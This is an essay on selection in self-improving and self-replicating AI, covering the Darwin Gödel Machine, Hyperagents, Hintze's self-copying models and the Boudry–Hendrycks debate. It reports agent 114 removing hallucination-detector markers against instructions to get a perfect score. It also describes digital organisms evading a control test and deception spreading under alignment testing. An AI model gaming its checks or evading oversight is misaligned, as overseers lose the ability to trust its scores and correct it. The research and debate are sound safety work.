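In Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), *Darwin Gödel Machine* (DGM), an agent is Python code around a language model whose weights never change. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this code a scaffold in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*. It includes the agent's prompts, memory, tools and control logic. The first DGM agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing files or replacing their entire contents.

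The archive starts with this one agent. In each round, the software picks a parent from the archive. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, usually reads the log of a task the parent failed. o1 proposes one general improvement, and the parent makes that change to its own code. The software tests the new agent on ten programming tasks, and on more if it does well. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if its score is low. Otherwise the software discards it.

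The rule for picking parents, like ShinkaEvolve's, favors agents with high scores and few children, but it counts only children that work. An agent that scores 50% is about ten times as likely to be picked as one that scores 20% if neither has children. Once the better agent has nine working children and the other still has none, they are about equally likely to be picked. Agents with perfect scores can't become parents.

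A single change can therefore contribute to both terms of the Price equation, selection and transmission. In the main run, agent 24 gained a tool that replaces an exact piece of text in a file instead of overwriting the whole file. Such a tool helps an agent fix bugs in other people's software, which raises its score. It also helps the agent edit itself without breaking anything, and its children inherit the tool. Many of the later improvements arose in this agent's descendants.

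### Results since 2025

Zhang, Hu and colleagues used two benchmarks. SWE-bench asks agents to fix real problems in Python projects, while Polyglot has shorter tasks in several languages. After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench and from 14% to 38% on a set of 50 Polyglot tasks. The researchers also tried three simpler versions:

| Version | Best SWE-bench score | Best Polyglot score | Attempts that gave a working agent (SWE-bench) |
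|---|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| First agent does all the editing | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| No archive, always edits the newest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |
| Always edits the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% | not reported |

On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, so about a third of the gain on the 50 tasks did not carry over. A smaller gain is expected when a loop picks the best of many agents on a small test.

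The agent evolved on SWE-bench also did well on another benchmark and with another model. It scored 28.9% on Polyglot. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 19.0% for the first agent with the same model. This is good evidence that most of the improvement was real. The agent evolved on Polyglot, however, beat the first agent by only about one point with either of two Claude models.

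Later systems have reached much higher scores, partly because they use better models. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists 56.7% on 60 SWE-bench tasks for the Huxley-Gödel Machine and 78.3% for the Mendel Gödel Machine. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), agents can compare their logs from several tasks, or their own log with one from another lineage, before editing themselves. With the small open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, changing only the scaffold raised the Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3%. The same scaffold scored 96.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

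### How much came from selection

The run without an archive is close to a neutral control, because every working child replaces its parent whatever its score. Selection acts only against agents that can no longer edit code. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) reanalyzed the DGM's public logs and used this run to estimate what the edits achieve without selection on score. The run started at 20%, and its best agent reached only 23.3%.

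Edits in the full DGM were not much better on average, raising the SWE-bench score by 1.1 points, but they varied a great deal. A typical edit fixed about seven tasks and broke about six others. Children also inherited most of their parents' advantages. If one parent scored ten points higher than another, its children scored about 6.5 points higher on average.

These are good conditions for selection. He simulated the run with edits whose effects on the score averaged zero but varied as much as those of the real edits. In the median simulation, the best score reached 51%, close to the 50% in the real run. Selection among undirected edits is therefore enough to explain the rise, though the simulation doesn't show that it was the cause.

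He also tested whether the edits fixed the failures that had prompted them. Because the software had chosen those failures at random, he could compare each one with the parent's other failures. In 145 cases, the child solved the chosen task 12 times, compared with 16.4 expected by chance. The DGM asks o1 for general improvements, so its advice may still be useful. In a separate experiment, a small model was shown a question it had failed and the right answer before rewriting its own instructions. It then answered that question correctly in 14 of 27 cases, compared with 7.6 expected by chance.

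Zhang, Hu and colleagues attribute part of the DGM's success to agents getting better at improving themselves. He found no sign that higher-scoring agents made better edits, but self-editing agents did break themselves less often. The share of their attempts that produced a working agent rose from 43% in the first half of the SWE-bench run to 55% in the second. When the first agent did all the editing, the share fell from 42% to 23%.

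Self-editing alone can't explain this difference, because agents also edited themselves in the version without an archive, where only 32.5% of attempts worked. Perhaps agents need both self-editing and an archive that preserves the reliable editors. But each version had only one run on SWE-bench, so the difference may be partly due to chance.

### The agent that removed the markers

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also used the DGM on a problem with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its context became very long, the model sometimes wrote an imaginary tool call and result instead of using the tool. In one example, it reported that six software tests had passed when it had not run them.

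To detect this, the scaffold added markers to its log whenever the model really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating the log. An agent could earn up to one point per task for avoiding such hallucinations. An agent with no hallucinations could earn up to one more point if the model used tools in all its calls. The final score was the average over three SWE-bench tasks, so the maximum was 2. The researchers hid the checking code from the agents while the agents edited themselves.

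The run lasted 150 rounds. Agents in one lineage first improved the logging of tool use, then tried several remedies, such as deleting imaginary tool calls from the model's output. Agent 96 in this lineage scored 1.67, or five of the six possible points, without exploiting the detector.

Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after two edits in its lineage. The second edit replaced the markers with a different log format, despite instructions not to change them. The model could still invent tool calls, but it no longer had any markers to imitate, so the detector found nothing. A comment in the new code describes the change only as using a structured format.

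Like the evaluator that accepted a program's false length, this detector relied on something the evolving code produced. Hiding the checking code didn't help, because the markers were in code the agent could edit. This exploit would not have worked if separate software had recorded the tool calls.

The experiment documents one exploit in one run with three tasks, though people often cite it as a warning about self-improving AI. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also say that this kind of hacking happened more often when the agents could see the checking functions. That is plausible, but they give no counts, so the size of the effect is unknown.

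It is also unclear whether the exploit could have spread. The researchers say they changed only the number of tasks and the scoring. If perfect scorers were still barred from becoming parents, and 2.0 now counted as perfect, agent 114 could not have had descendants. The run would then show that the loop can find an exploit and rank it first, but not that later generations would inherit it.

A self-editing agent can pick up whatever behavior its benchmark rewards. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) describes an attack that uses a malicious benchmark to try to give the DGM a lasting tendency to write insecure code.

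### Judging agents by their descendants

If agents differ in how well they improve themselves, their own scores may be a poor guide to which ones should be parents. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, instead judge an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. They divide the total number of tests the clade's members have passed by the total number those members have taken.

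Suppose agent A passes six of ten tests and its three children pass three each, so its clade has passed 15 of 40, or 37.5%. Agent B passes four tests, but its three children pass six each, so its clade has passed 22 of 40, or 55%. The DGM would pick A as a parent about 2.7 times as often as B, whereas the Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually pick B.

For each agent, the system draws a random number near the agent's estimate, with a wider spread if its clade has taken few tests, and picks the agent with the highest number. An agent from a little-tested clade can therefore be picked even if its estimate isn't the highest. The system also gives agents one test at a time, so it can stop testing an agent that keeps failing.

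Wang and colleagues measured how well each system's rule predicted long-term improvement. The correlations were 0.78 and 0.63 on the two benchmarks for the clade estimate, and between 0.27 and 0.44 for the rules of the DGM and another earlier system. The final scores were closer. Of 60 tasks, the system using the clade estimate solved 34 (56.7%), while the two older systems solved 32 and 30. The saving in computing time, by a factor of 2.38, is more impressive.

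The paper also proves that a system with access to an agent's true clade value could act as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes, among other things, that only the final agent matters and that searching for proofs uses no resources. The true value depends on the best agent that a clade will eventually produce, whereas the system uses an average over existing agents. The theorem therefore motivates the method but does not guarantee that it works.

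Scores are largely inherited, so the results of an agent's descendants are also evidence about the agent itself. Cattle breeders similarly judge a bull by its daughters' milk. The clade estimate may work for this simpler reason, rather than by finding agents that are good at self-improvement. But if many descendants inherit an exploit, pooling their scores would raise the estimates for all their ancestors, and the loop would then devote more attempts to that part of the tree.

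### When agents choose the parents

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made more of the process editable. Each agent has one part that does the task and another that modifies agents, and the second part can also rewrite itself.

Their best evidence that the ability to improve agents can be inherited comes from moving evolved agents to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad math problems. The agents had evolved on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, and they scored zero on the new task at first. The researchers then gave the modifying part 50 rounds to improve the task part, without letting it change itself. The median gain was 0.63 when they transferred both parts, 0.62 with only the modifying part, 0.10 with only the task part, and zero with neither.

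Part of this gain was probably easy, since the original task agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format. A modifying part that reliably fixed formats would look much better. Still, the result shows that an agent's value as a parent can be almost independent of its own score.

In the main experiments, agents could not change the tasks, the evaluator or the rule for choosing parents. A preliminary experiment let them edit the rule for choosing parents. The rule initially chose at random, and in every round the newest agent in the archive chose the parents using its own version of the rule. The average test score on paper review and robot rewards rose from 0.030 to 0.491, compared with 0.428 when the choice stayed random and 0.532 with the researchers' own rule. With five runs of each method, none of the differences between methods was statistically significant.

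In every run, the agents soon replaced random choice with a standard formula that adds a bonus to an agent's score if it has few children. Some later added bonuses for diversity, recent agents and top scorers, or increased exploration when progress stalled. The paper reports no rule that singled out the lineage of the agent that wrote the rule.

However, this setup would make such a rule easy to keep. Suppose an agent used a rule that selected only parents with the same rule. The next child would usually inherit the rule, become the newest agent and use it to select the next parents, so the rule could stay in use even if other lineages scored higher. A fair rule is easier to replace because it can select a parent with a different rule. The recency bonus is a mild version of the same problem, since the newest agent applies it, but it is also useful for exploring new designs.

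### Selected for scoring or for being copied

In the DGM, the outer software does all the copying, and agents can't edit the rule for choosing parents. A lineage can therefore grow faster either by scoring higher or by producing more children that work. The second reproductive advantage doesn't depend on the score. For the same number of attempts, a lineage in which half the edits work adds 1.5 times as many agents to the archive as one in which a third do, and each new agent is another possible parent.

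He compares this to mutational robustness in biology, where populations evolve so that fewer mutations are harmful. It also resembles the suspected selection for models that are easy to merge. In both cases the trait helps its carriers get copied, but I wouldn't call it self-favoring, because the designers want agents whose offspring work.

Agent 114 was reward hacking when it removed the markers. Its only known advantage was a higher score, and removing the markers would bring no benefit if the researchers repaired the detector. Interfering with a check on its own behavior looks more self-interested than returning a wrong answer, but none of these experiments shows that selection favored an agent for promoting its own copying at the expense of the loop's purpose.

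To tell the two apart, researchers need a situation in which a higher score leads to fewer copies. The DGM's ban on perfect scorers creates one, because an agent that solves every task has no offspring, while one that fails a single task can have many. Selection for copying could therefore favor agents that fall just short of a perfect score, whether deliberately or by accident. The evidence would be a lineage that keeps failing a task under this rule but solves it when perfect scorers are allowed to reproduce. Agent 114 instead reached a perfect score and, if the ban applied to it, lost its chance to have offspring.

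When agents write the selection rule, researchers could run a more direct test by applying rules written by agents from different lineages to the same archive. If each rule gave its author's lineage a better chance of being selected than the other rules did, that would show favoritism. To show that selection had favored this bias, researchers would also need to find that these rules spread more than in a neutral control, even when the agents carrying them scored no higher than their rivals.

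## Language models that copy themselves

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, software outside the agents copied them and chose which ones had offspring. In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026), small language models instead produced their own offspring. The main experiment scored no other task, so selection acted only on reproduction.

### A text that trains its own offspring

A language model can't normally read its own weights, so Hintze's models reproduce through a text that serves as their genome. The text is both a program and training data. Software called the box runs the program, which trains a new model from scratch to recite the same text. That recitation becomes the next generation's genome. The mathematician John von Neumann's earlier self-reproducing machine likewise needed a description of itself that it could both follow and copy.

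The model picks each character partly at random, so it sometimes makes mistakes, which are the mutations. A model that has memorized its text well makes fewer. The box never inspects or edits the text, and it isolates the models from the network and from one another's files.

The first ancestor had about 1.2 million weights. Hintze followed it for three generations, and in each one 14 or 15 of the 20 offspring texts were exact copies. The rest didn't work, because almost any error breaks a program. To test inheritance, Hintze added comments, which the program ignores. In one working copy, the word "ever" had become "evs.", and all 20 of that model's offspring had the same error. The models therefore met two of Lewontin's conditions, variation and inheritance.

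### Fast copies and working copies

Hintze tested whether selection could improve copying by starting a population of 100 from a deliberately poor copier. Only about 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies. The copier's training settings came from lines of text that an error could damage without breaking the whole program, so mutations could change the model gradually.

Each member could use 40 units of computing per generation. Its own training took part of this, and producing each offspring took one unit. The ancestor's training took 15.6 units, which left enough for 24 offspring. The box pooled all the offspring and drew 100 at random for the next generation. Broken ones took up places but left no offspring.

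Exact copying rose from 5.5% to 92% over 16 generations. The population came close to dying out first, with only 7 to 12 working members in generations 1 to 3. Two mutations explain the recovery, and all 88 working members of the last generation had inherited both:

| Member | Training cost | Offspring | Exact copies among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 15.6 | 24 | 2 |
| First mutation | 18.5 | 21 | 12 |
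| Both mutations | 14.5 | 25 | 21 |

The first mutation made training use more resources, which reduced the number of offspring, but it spread because far more of them were exact copies. This was a single run and Hintze reports no neutral control, but the counts show directly why these two lineages did better than the others.

An earlier run from the same ancestor died out in generation 18. In that run, the chance of becoming a parent was proportional to replication speed, measured as one divided by the training cost. A mutation destroyed one member's settings so that it barely trained its model. In generation 17 this mutant was chosen in 99 of the 100 parent draws, and its offspring could not replicate.

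The mutant exploited a proxy, much as the KV-cache rules did when they scored well by discarding nothing. Replication speed was supposed to indicate reproductive success, but the easiest way to copy quickly was to skip the training that made reproduction possible. The mutant produced an enormous number of offspring, but none of them reproduced, so its lineage ended.

Hintze concludes that fitness depends on viable descendants, meaning offspring that can reproduce in turn. The fixed budget allowed viability to affect selection over generations, even though the box still didn't check offspring before drawing them. A member that spent nothing on training could have at most 40 offspring. If the other 99 members had 24 each, its broken offspring would fill less than 2% of the next generation and then the lineage would end, while accurate copiers gained a little more in every generation. The speed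 rule set no such limit, so one sterile mutant could replace almost the whole population at once.

Biologists had found a similar trade-off in digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete for computing time. Wilke and colleagues (2001), in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates*, confirmed that the fastest replicator doesn't always win. According to Caltech's account of the work, when mutations are frequent, a slower type can win if mutations do less harm to its offspring. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* therefore treats robustness to mutation as part of fitness, alongside replication speed. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges agents by their descendants, which could detect the same problem, but only after those descendants have taken some tests.

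### Drift in unselected content

Hintze also followed three single lineages for longer. At each step, a few offspring competed and the best one replaced the parent, even if it was worse.

The first lineage carried a short story by Ambrose Bierce, which the models copied but never used. Selection favored models that copied reliably with few resources, and the resources needed per copy fell more than 20,000-fold. The models lost their attention layer, which relates each word to earlier ones, because reciting one fixed text doesn't require it. Over 300 steps, the story lost its title, picked up misspellings and shrank from 2,141 characters to 1,282. Hintze counts this as drift, but selection may have caused some of the shrinking, since a shorter story took fewer resources to copy.

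The second lineage carried 100 facts as questions and answers. The ancestor answered all the questions correctly. After 300 steps, 26 of the lines contained errors and the model answered 84 questions correctly. Selection again favored only copying, but this time it produced no improvement.

In the third lineage, fitness was the score on a simple game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. The text included a table of moves for the game. The score started at 47.5% and was perfect after 107 steps. Hintze had designed the ancestor to vary this table much more than the rest of its text, so the models could try new moves without losing their ability to reproduce. Mutating the table directly with ordinary software improved the score about as fast, so the language model gave no advantage in the search.

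Even in this lineage, parts that didn't affect the score deteriorated. One mutation doubled the resources needed for copying, and another damaged the mechanism that varied the table. A safety behavior that isn't selected for could erode the same way, as with merged models scored only on math. The rate would depend on how accurately the models were copied and whether the behavior was tied to something that affected fitness.

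### When the weights are the genome

Because training every offspring from scratch takes a lot of computation, Hintze tried passing on the weights themselves. In this version, the text a model recites is a program that copies its weights with small random changes. A mistake in the recitation can ruin a copy, but offspring inherit only the weights. Software chose the parents by their score on the block game, provided that their program worked. Each extra block a model handled correctly gave it 20% more offspring on average.

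Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. The average score of working members on the game rose from 50% to only 57–60%. The copying program took up most of the text, so mutations that changed the text usually damaged the program rather than improving the moves. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out.

Twelve populations with a one-in-10,000 chance of changing each weight survived because they stopped mutating. Two stray characters had turned the instruction that changed the weights into a comment, so the program copied the weights exactly. This change arose independently in all 12 populations. With 10,761 weights, about two-thirds of normal offspring would carry at least one mutation, and some of those mutations were fatal. Members that copied their weights exactly lost no offspring to mutations.

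Hintze then gave zero fitness to any offspring identical to its parent. All 80 populations under this rule died out, some because of harmful mutations and others because too few offspring differed from their parents.

### Why perfect copying ends evolution

Once every copy is exact, a population can lose existing lineages, but no new types can arise. When only one type is left, the population can no longer evolve, like the thousand identical instances in the first section.

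Selection can favor exact copying because harmful mutations reduce fitness immediately, while useful ones are rare and may take many generations to appear. Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) tested this with digital organisms in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*. They put organisms that never mutated in competition with otherwise identical ones that mutated at the best rate for long-term improvement. In all 50 runs, the organisms that never mutated drove the others extinct in fewer than 40 generations.

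This outcome depends on the problem. Mutation rates evolved to nearly the best level when organisms could improve without first getting worse, but evolved to be far too low when organisms had to pass through a wide range of worse designs to reach a better one. Programs are often like the second case, because changing one part may break them until another part changes too.

Shvartzman and Ram (2024), in *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, saw the same tendency in 1,000 small neural networks that copied their own genomes. Over 6,000 generations the mutation rate fell 175-fold, to about one mutation in every 25 copies. The networks also had to recognize handwritten digits, and those that did it better produced more offspring. Yet some mutations that became common made copying more accurate while slightly reducing digit recognition. In two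 cases, a little of the training effort had shifted from digits to copying.

In living organisms, chance and the resources that accurate copying takes keep the mutation rate above zero. Hintze points out that a language model has no such minimum, because a computer can copy a file of weights perfectly. An AI system that spreads by copying its weights therefore doesn't evolve through changes to them.

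A model that copies itself could still evolve through other material it passes on. According to Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI*, notes left by earlier instances of a small model helped later ones raise their success rate from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation. This shows inherited learning, but it doesn't show that selection favored some notes over others.

### The cost for large models

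Almost all of these experiments used models with about 10,000 to 1.2 million weights. Hintze also tried the process with Qwen3-0.6B, which has 600 million weights but is still among the smallest general-purpose language models. Its genome could not hold everything the model had learned, so the parent also generated text to train its offspring.

After about a billion tokens of training, most of the genomes the offspring produced worked, but its knowledge was still much poorer than its parent's. After two billion tokens, which took about two days on a data-center chip, it had recovered only a third of its parent's advantage over random guessing on seven benchmarks. Hintze estimates that more training would raise this to about 41% at most, but that ceiling is uncertain because a straight line with no ceiling fits the results equally well.

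Hintze estimates that training 100 better-taught offspring would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card. The same work would take about 16 days on 100 cards, so the computing required is a bigger barrier for an individual than for a large company. Models as large as today's leading systems would need far more computing, and each generation would probably lose more knowledge.

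Five of nine leading models wrote a working genome when asked, as did two open-weight models. The smallest of these had 27 billion weights, 45 times as many as Qwen3-0.6B. So no model in the study was both small enough to reproduce by teaching without much compute and capable enough to write the genome itself.

Copying the weights exactly and then fine-tuning each copy on a text that it inherits and changes would take less compute. Hintze suggests this method but did not test it.

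### Organisms that stopped replicating when tested

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes a case in which digital organisms escaped selection against them. Charles Ofria was studying how the organisms cope with high mutation rates and wanted to stop them from evolving to replicate faster.

Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Replication rates stayed level at first, then began to rise.

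Ofria found that the test always used the same inputs. The organisms had evolved not to replicate when given those inputs, so they passed the test and then replicated quickly in the real environment. Ofria changed the test to use the same random inputs as the real environment. The organisms then evolved to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their replication. An organism that skipped them half the time had a 50% chance of looking slow during the test.

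The fix that finally worked was to track replication rates along each lineage in the real environment and delete any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors. A fast replicator could then no longer escape detection by appearing slow in one short test.

The organisms did not need to understand the test for this to happen. The test deleted fast mutants that replicated during it and kept those that didn't, so it selected for evading the test. The account includes no counts or neutral control, so it is hard to say how easily this would happen again.

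### Self-favoring or just good at being copied

Calling the winners in the fixed-budget population self-favoring would add nothing. They made more working copies, which was all the experiment required, and they harmed their rivals only by outcompeting them. The mutant that wiped out the speed-selected population fits the term even less well, because its own lineage died too.

The populations that stopped mutating are harder to classify. The change helped its carriers leave more working copies without raising their score on the game, and it ended the adaptation that the experiment was meant to study. That meets the definition used here, although the designer of a loop meant to preserve a good model would want the same change. Shvartzman and Ram's networks also gave up a little of their score for more reliable copying, but reliable copying was part of what they were trained to do.

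Ofria's organisms are the strongest case. Halting replication is normally a handicap, and it helped only because it let fast replicators survive a test meant to remove them. Selection therefore favored a behavior that protected its carriers by defeating the experimenter's control. The behavior also exploited a flawed test, which shows that the same behavior can be both reward hacking and self-favoring.

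An exploit doesn't always give an advantage to the program that uses it. In another case from the same collection, a program evolved for software repair deleted the files that held the correct answers. The evaluator then gave perfect scores to that program and all its rivals.

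## Whether selection under human control can favor selfish AI

Ofria wrote the test and could delete any organism, but a way around his control still spread through selection. Researchers disagree about how far results like this apply to AI. Some expect competition to favor selfish systems even when people build them and choose which ones to copy. Others compare those people to animal breeders, who mostly end up with tame animals.

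### Competition and weaker constraints

Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens safety measures, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

He illustrates the process with a hypothetical story. Companies give their agents goals, such as planning a marketing campaign, and constraints, such as not breaking the law. Some less responsible companies tell their agents only to avoid getting caught breaking the law. An agent with this looser constraint can do everything a law-abiding agent can, and occasionally something more profitable, so it tends to earn more and other companies copy it. Months go by without a problem, so people stop checking the agents closely. A careful developer can't prevent this alone, since less careful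 ones will build agents that outcompete the safe ones.

Whether an agent with more options leaves more copies depends on enforcement. Suppose breaking a rule earns an agent's owner 10 units and getting caught costs 100. Breaking the rule is profitable on average only if the authorities catch the agent less than one time in ten. Hendrycks allows for this, since his agents risk getting caught only when the fines are smaller than the profits, and he proposes institutions that encourage cooperation as one remedy. His argument is therefore most convincing where violations are hard to detect.

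### The comparison with domestic animals

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich (2024) reply to Hendrycks that evolution can be more or less Darwinian in several respects, so meeting Lewontin's conditions doesn't determine what a process will produce. They argue that who controls reproduction matters most. In an essay for Human Progress, Boudry gives dogs as an example. Breeders select strongly against attacks on people, but they bred pit bulls for aggression toward other animals, which shows that the outcome depends on what breeders want.

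On this view, AI systems are already domesticated. Companies, regulators and customers all favor models that are obedient and helpful, even to the point of flattery. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly argues that selection for usefulness produces submissive systems with no desire to dominate. But Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that the danger could be grave if AI systems "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision.

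Human control over reproduction is a weaker guarantee than the comparison suggests. *Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human evolution* describes Darwin's distinction between methodical and unconscious selection by people. In methodical selection, a breeder aims for a particular result. In unconscious selection, people keep the animals they value most and destroy the worst without intending to change the breed, but it still changes a great deal. Customers who keep using the chatbot they like best are practicing unconscious selection.

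Selection under human control can go wrong because people can decide exactly which systems to copy without knowing which traits they are copying. The silent calculators spread this way in a market where the experimenters controlled every step of copying.

The biology is also more complicated than the comparison implies. *A universally applicable definition for domestication* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2025) disputes the common assumption that domestic species are simply those under human control.

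### Breeders and ecosystems

In 2026, *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry in *PNAS*, distinguished "breeder" scenarios, where people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, Müller and colleagues accept that breeder-like control makes a catastrophe less likely. But they worry that a language model could work out which abilities it still needs to replicate and find the code for them without waiting for a chance mutation, much as bacteria pick up genes for antibiotic resistance.

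Boudry answered in *Domesticated, Not Feral*, a letter to the journal. *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* gives the longer version of his argument and quotes *Evolvable AI* at length. One disagreement is about the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Müller and colleagues see as a step toward an ecosystem. Boudry points out that people chose its benchmarks and that none of its agents reproduced on their own in the wild.

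He is right about that experiment. But although the researchers chose the benchmark, they did not control how agents would score well on it, and agent 114 did so by removing the markers. In the later Hyperagents work, researchers also let agents edit the rule for choosing parents. People choose how much control to keep over copying, and they can give it up gradually.

The two sides also disagree about whether selecting for intelligence makes AI harder to control. Müller and colleagues argue that farmers select animals for traits such as milk production, which don't affect how easy the animals are to control, while developers select AI for the cognitive ability that could undermine control. Boudry replies that people have selected chess programs for playing strength for decades without making them harder to control. This is a good answer to the claim that ability brings a desire to escape.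 It is a weaker answer to the claim that ability provides the means to escape, because a chess program can only choose moves, while a coding agent can disable a monitor with the same skill it uses to repair software.

Another disagreement concerns models that anyone can download and modify. Müller and colleagues say that when users, hobbyists and competitors all do the selecting, the process looks more like ecology than breeding. Boudry compares them to the many farmers who shaped medieval crops, and argues that their varied preferences make AI less likely to converge on one selfish type.

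Variety helps only where preferences differ. If most users want agents that make money or keep people's attention, selection will favor the same traits everywhere. Boudry accepts that people may breed AI for addictive or offensive purposes, but he attributes the harm to the breeders' intentions. This distinction affects the choice of remedy, since a government can prosecute a breeder but not a feral program, but it makes little difference to how much harm a fraudulent agent does.

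### Judging by behavior

In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues argue that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behavior, and limited testing can miss rare but catastrophic failures. For example, if a system fails once in a million tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of revealing the problem. If users give the system 100 million tasks, it will fail about 100 times.

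In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that breeders have always worked this way. They improved dogs for millennia without knowing any genetics. But a breeder can usually respond to a bad dog before it does much damage, whereas a developer may run thousands of copies of a system with the same flaw. A system that behaves differently when tested, as Ofria's organisms did, could also pass a much longer test of the same kind.

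Müller and colleagues also argue that deception gives AI leverage over people, which could help it gain the ability to replicate with heritable variation. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this behavior, but say it makes a move to the ecosystem scenario possible. But Hintze's work showed that a system that copies its weights exactly still needs some other inherited variation before it can evolve.

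Boudry doubts that current models deceive in the biological sense. A moth with false eyes on its wings has more offspring because it fools predators, but a deployed language model's future doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. He argues that what looks like deception is mostly imitation of text by people who deceive.

That may be true of a single conversation with a chatbot, but it is not true of loops in which a language model judges the candidates, because there a text that misleads the judge leaves more copies. Whether or not it counts as deceptive, the prompt that came to use its judge's vocabulary survived for this reason.

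Boudry also says that this conclusion would change with evidence that deceptive agents outcompete honest ones over many generations, with deceptiveness both inherited and advantageous. This is a fair standard, and Ofria's organisms come close to meeting it, but none of the language model experiments described so far does.

He adds that deception currently reduces an AI's fitness, because companies retrain models that show it. But companies can only select against deception they detect. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, gives each of a model's beliefs two values, one for how well it does on an alignment test and one for its actual effect. In the simulation, repeated testing can spread deceptive beliefs through the whole population. The simulation assumes a gap between test performance and actual effect, so it doesn't measure how large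 that gap is in real tests.

### Control in practice

The two sides agree more about policy than their exchange suggests. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, while Boudry objects that it ignores the benefits people lose by avoiding a technology such as nuclear power. But he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild, and he accepts that imperfect attempts to remove them would select for the ones hardest to remove, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. He expects a long contest like the one with computer viruses, not the end of humanity.

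Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to be able to measure how close a system is to open evolution. They propose checking whether the system can create new instances by itself, whether prompts, memories or code persist between instances, whether these vary, whether they are under selection, and whether the system has access to resources such as browsers and cloud computers. By this checklist, the Darwin Gödel Machine differs from a feral population mainly because it doesn't copy itself autonomously.

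Keeping control also takes effort from the people who have it. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), another paper by Lo and Zhao, models people who can check AI systems and favor the aligned ones. The people who check do the work, but others share the benefit. If everyone benefits equally, selection favors the people who leave the checking to others, and the control that kept AI aligned may disappear.

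This supports Hendrycks's worry about competition without assuming that AI has escaped human control. It also suggests why dogs are a favorable example, since the owner of a dangerous dog often suffers the consequences personally. Liability laws could give the owners of AI systems a similar reason to check them.

### Programs that design their successors

Harris assumes that people decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive, which favors the domestication argument. This amount is the program's fitness. But the programs design their own successors, and people can't choose the designs.

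In standard models of biological evolution, mutations are small, random and roughly reversible. An AI could instead redesign its successor completely in one generation. Lo and Zhao's simulation illustrates how much directed change can speed up adaptation. The simulated environment changed when only one member of the population in 10,000 was already suited to the new conditions. Selection alone took about 145 generations to remove 99% of the resulting loss in growth. Selection with inherited learning took 22 generations, and it took about six when agents also searched for improvements.

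Harris represents possible designs as an endless branching tree. Each program is a point on the tree, and its branches lead to the successors it might design, each with some probability. A lineage never returns to an earlier point. Selection changes how much of the population is on each branch.

Fitness doesn't have to rise in this model. If every program designs a single successor slightly worse than itself, there are no alternatives to select from, and fitness can fall toward zero.

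A program's long-term success depends on its lineage exponent, which measures how fast its descendants multiply in the long run. If *Z*(*s*) is the total size of its lineage after *s* generations, the exponent is

*g* = lim *Z*(*s*)^(1/*s*) as *s* → ∞

Each generation multiplies the size of the lineage by the mean fitness of its members, so the exponent is the geometric mean of those values over time. Suppose one lineage's mean fitness alternates between 4 and 1, while another's is always 2.2. The first has the higher arithmetic mean, 2.5, but it quadruples every two generations, so its exponent is 2. After 20 generations the first has grown about a million-fold and the second about seven-million-fold, and if these rates continue, the steadier lineage takes over.

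A descendant can never have a higher exponent than its ancestor, because the descendant's lineage is part of the ancestor's. Evolution in this model gradually removes the branches that have lost the potential their ancestors had.

### When fitness reaches its maximum

Harris proves that fitness approaches the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least a fixed chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only locked copies.

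For example, suppose a program has fitness 2 and makes a locked copy 10% of the time. The rest of the time it designs programs with fitness 1, whose descendants also have fitness 1.

| Generation | Share of locked copies with fitness 2 | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.00 |
| 1 | 10% | 1.10 |
| 5 | 64% | 1.64 |
| 10 | 98% | 1.98 |

Mean fitness drops at first because most of the new designs are worse. The locked copies then double every generation while the number of others stays the same.

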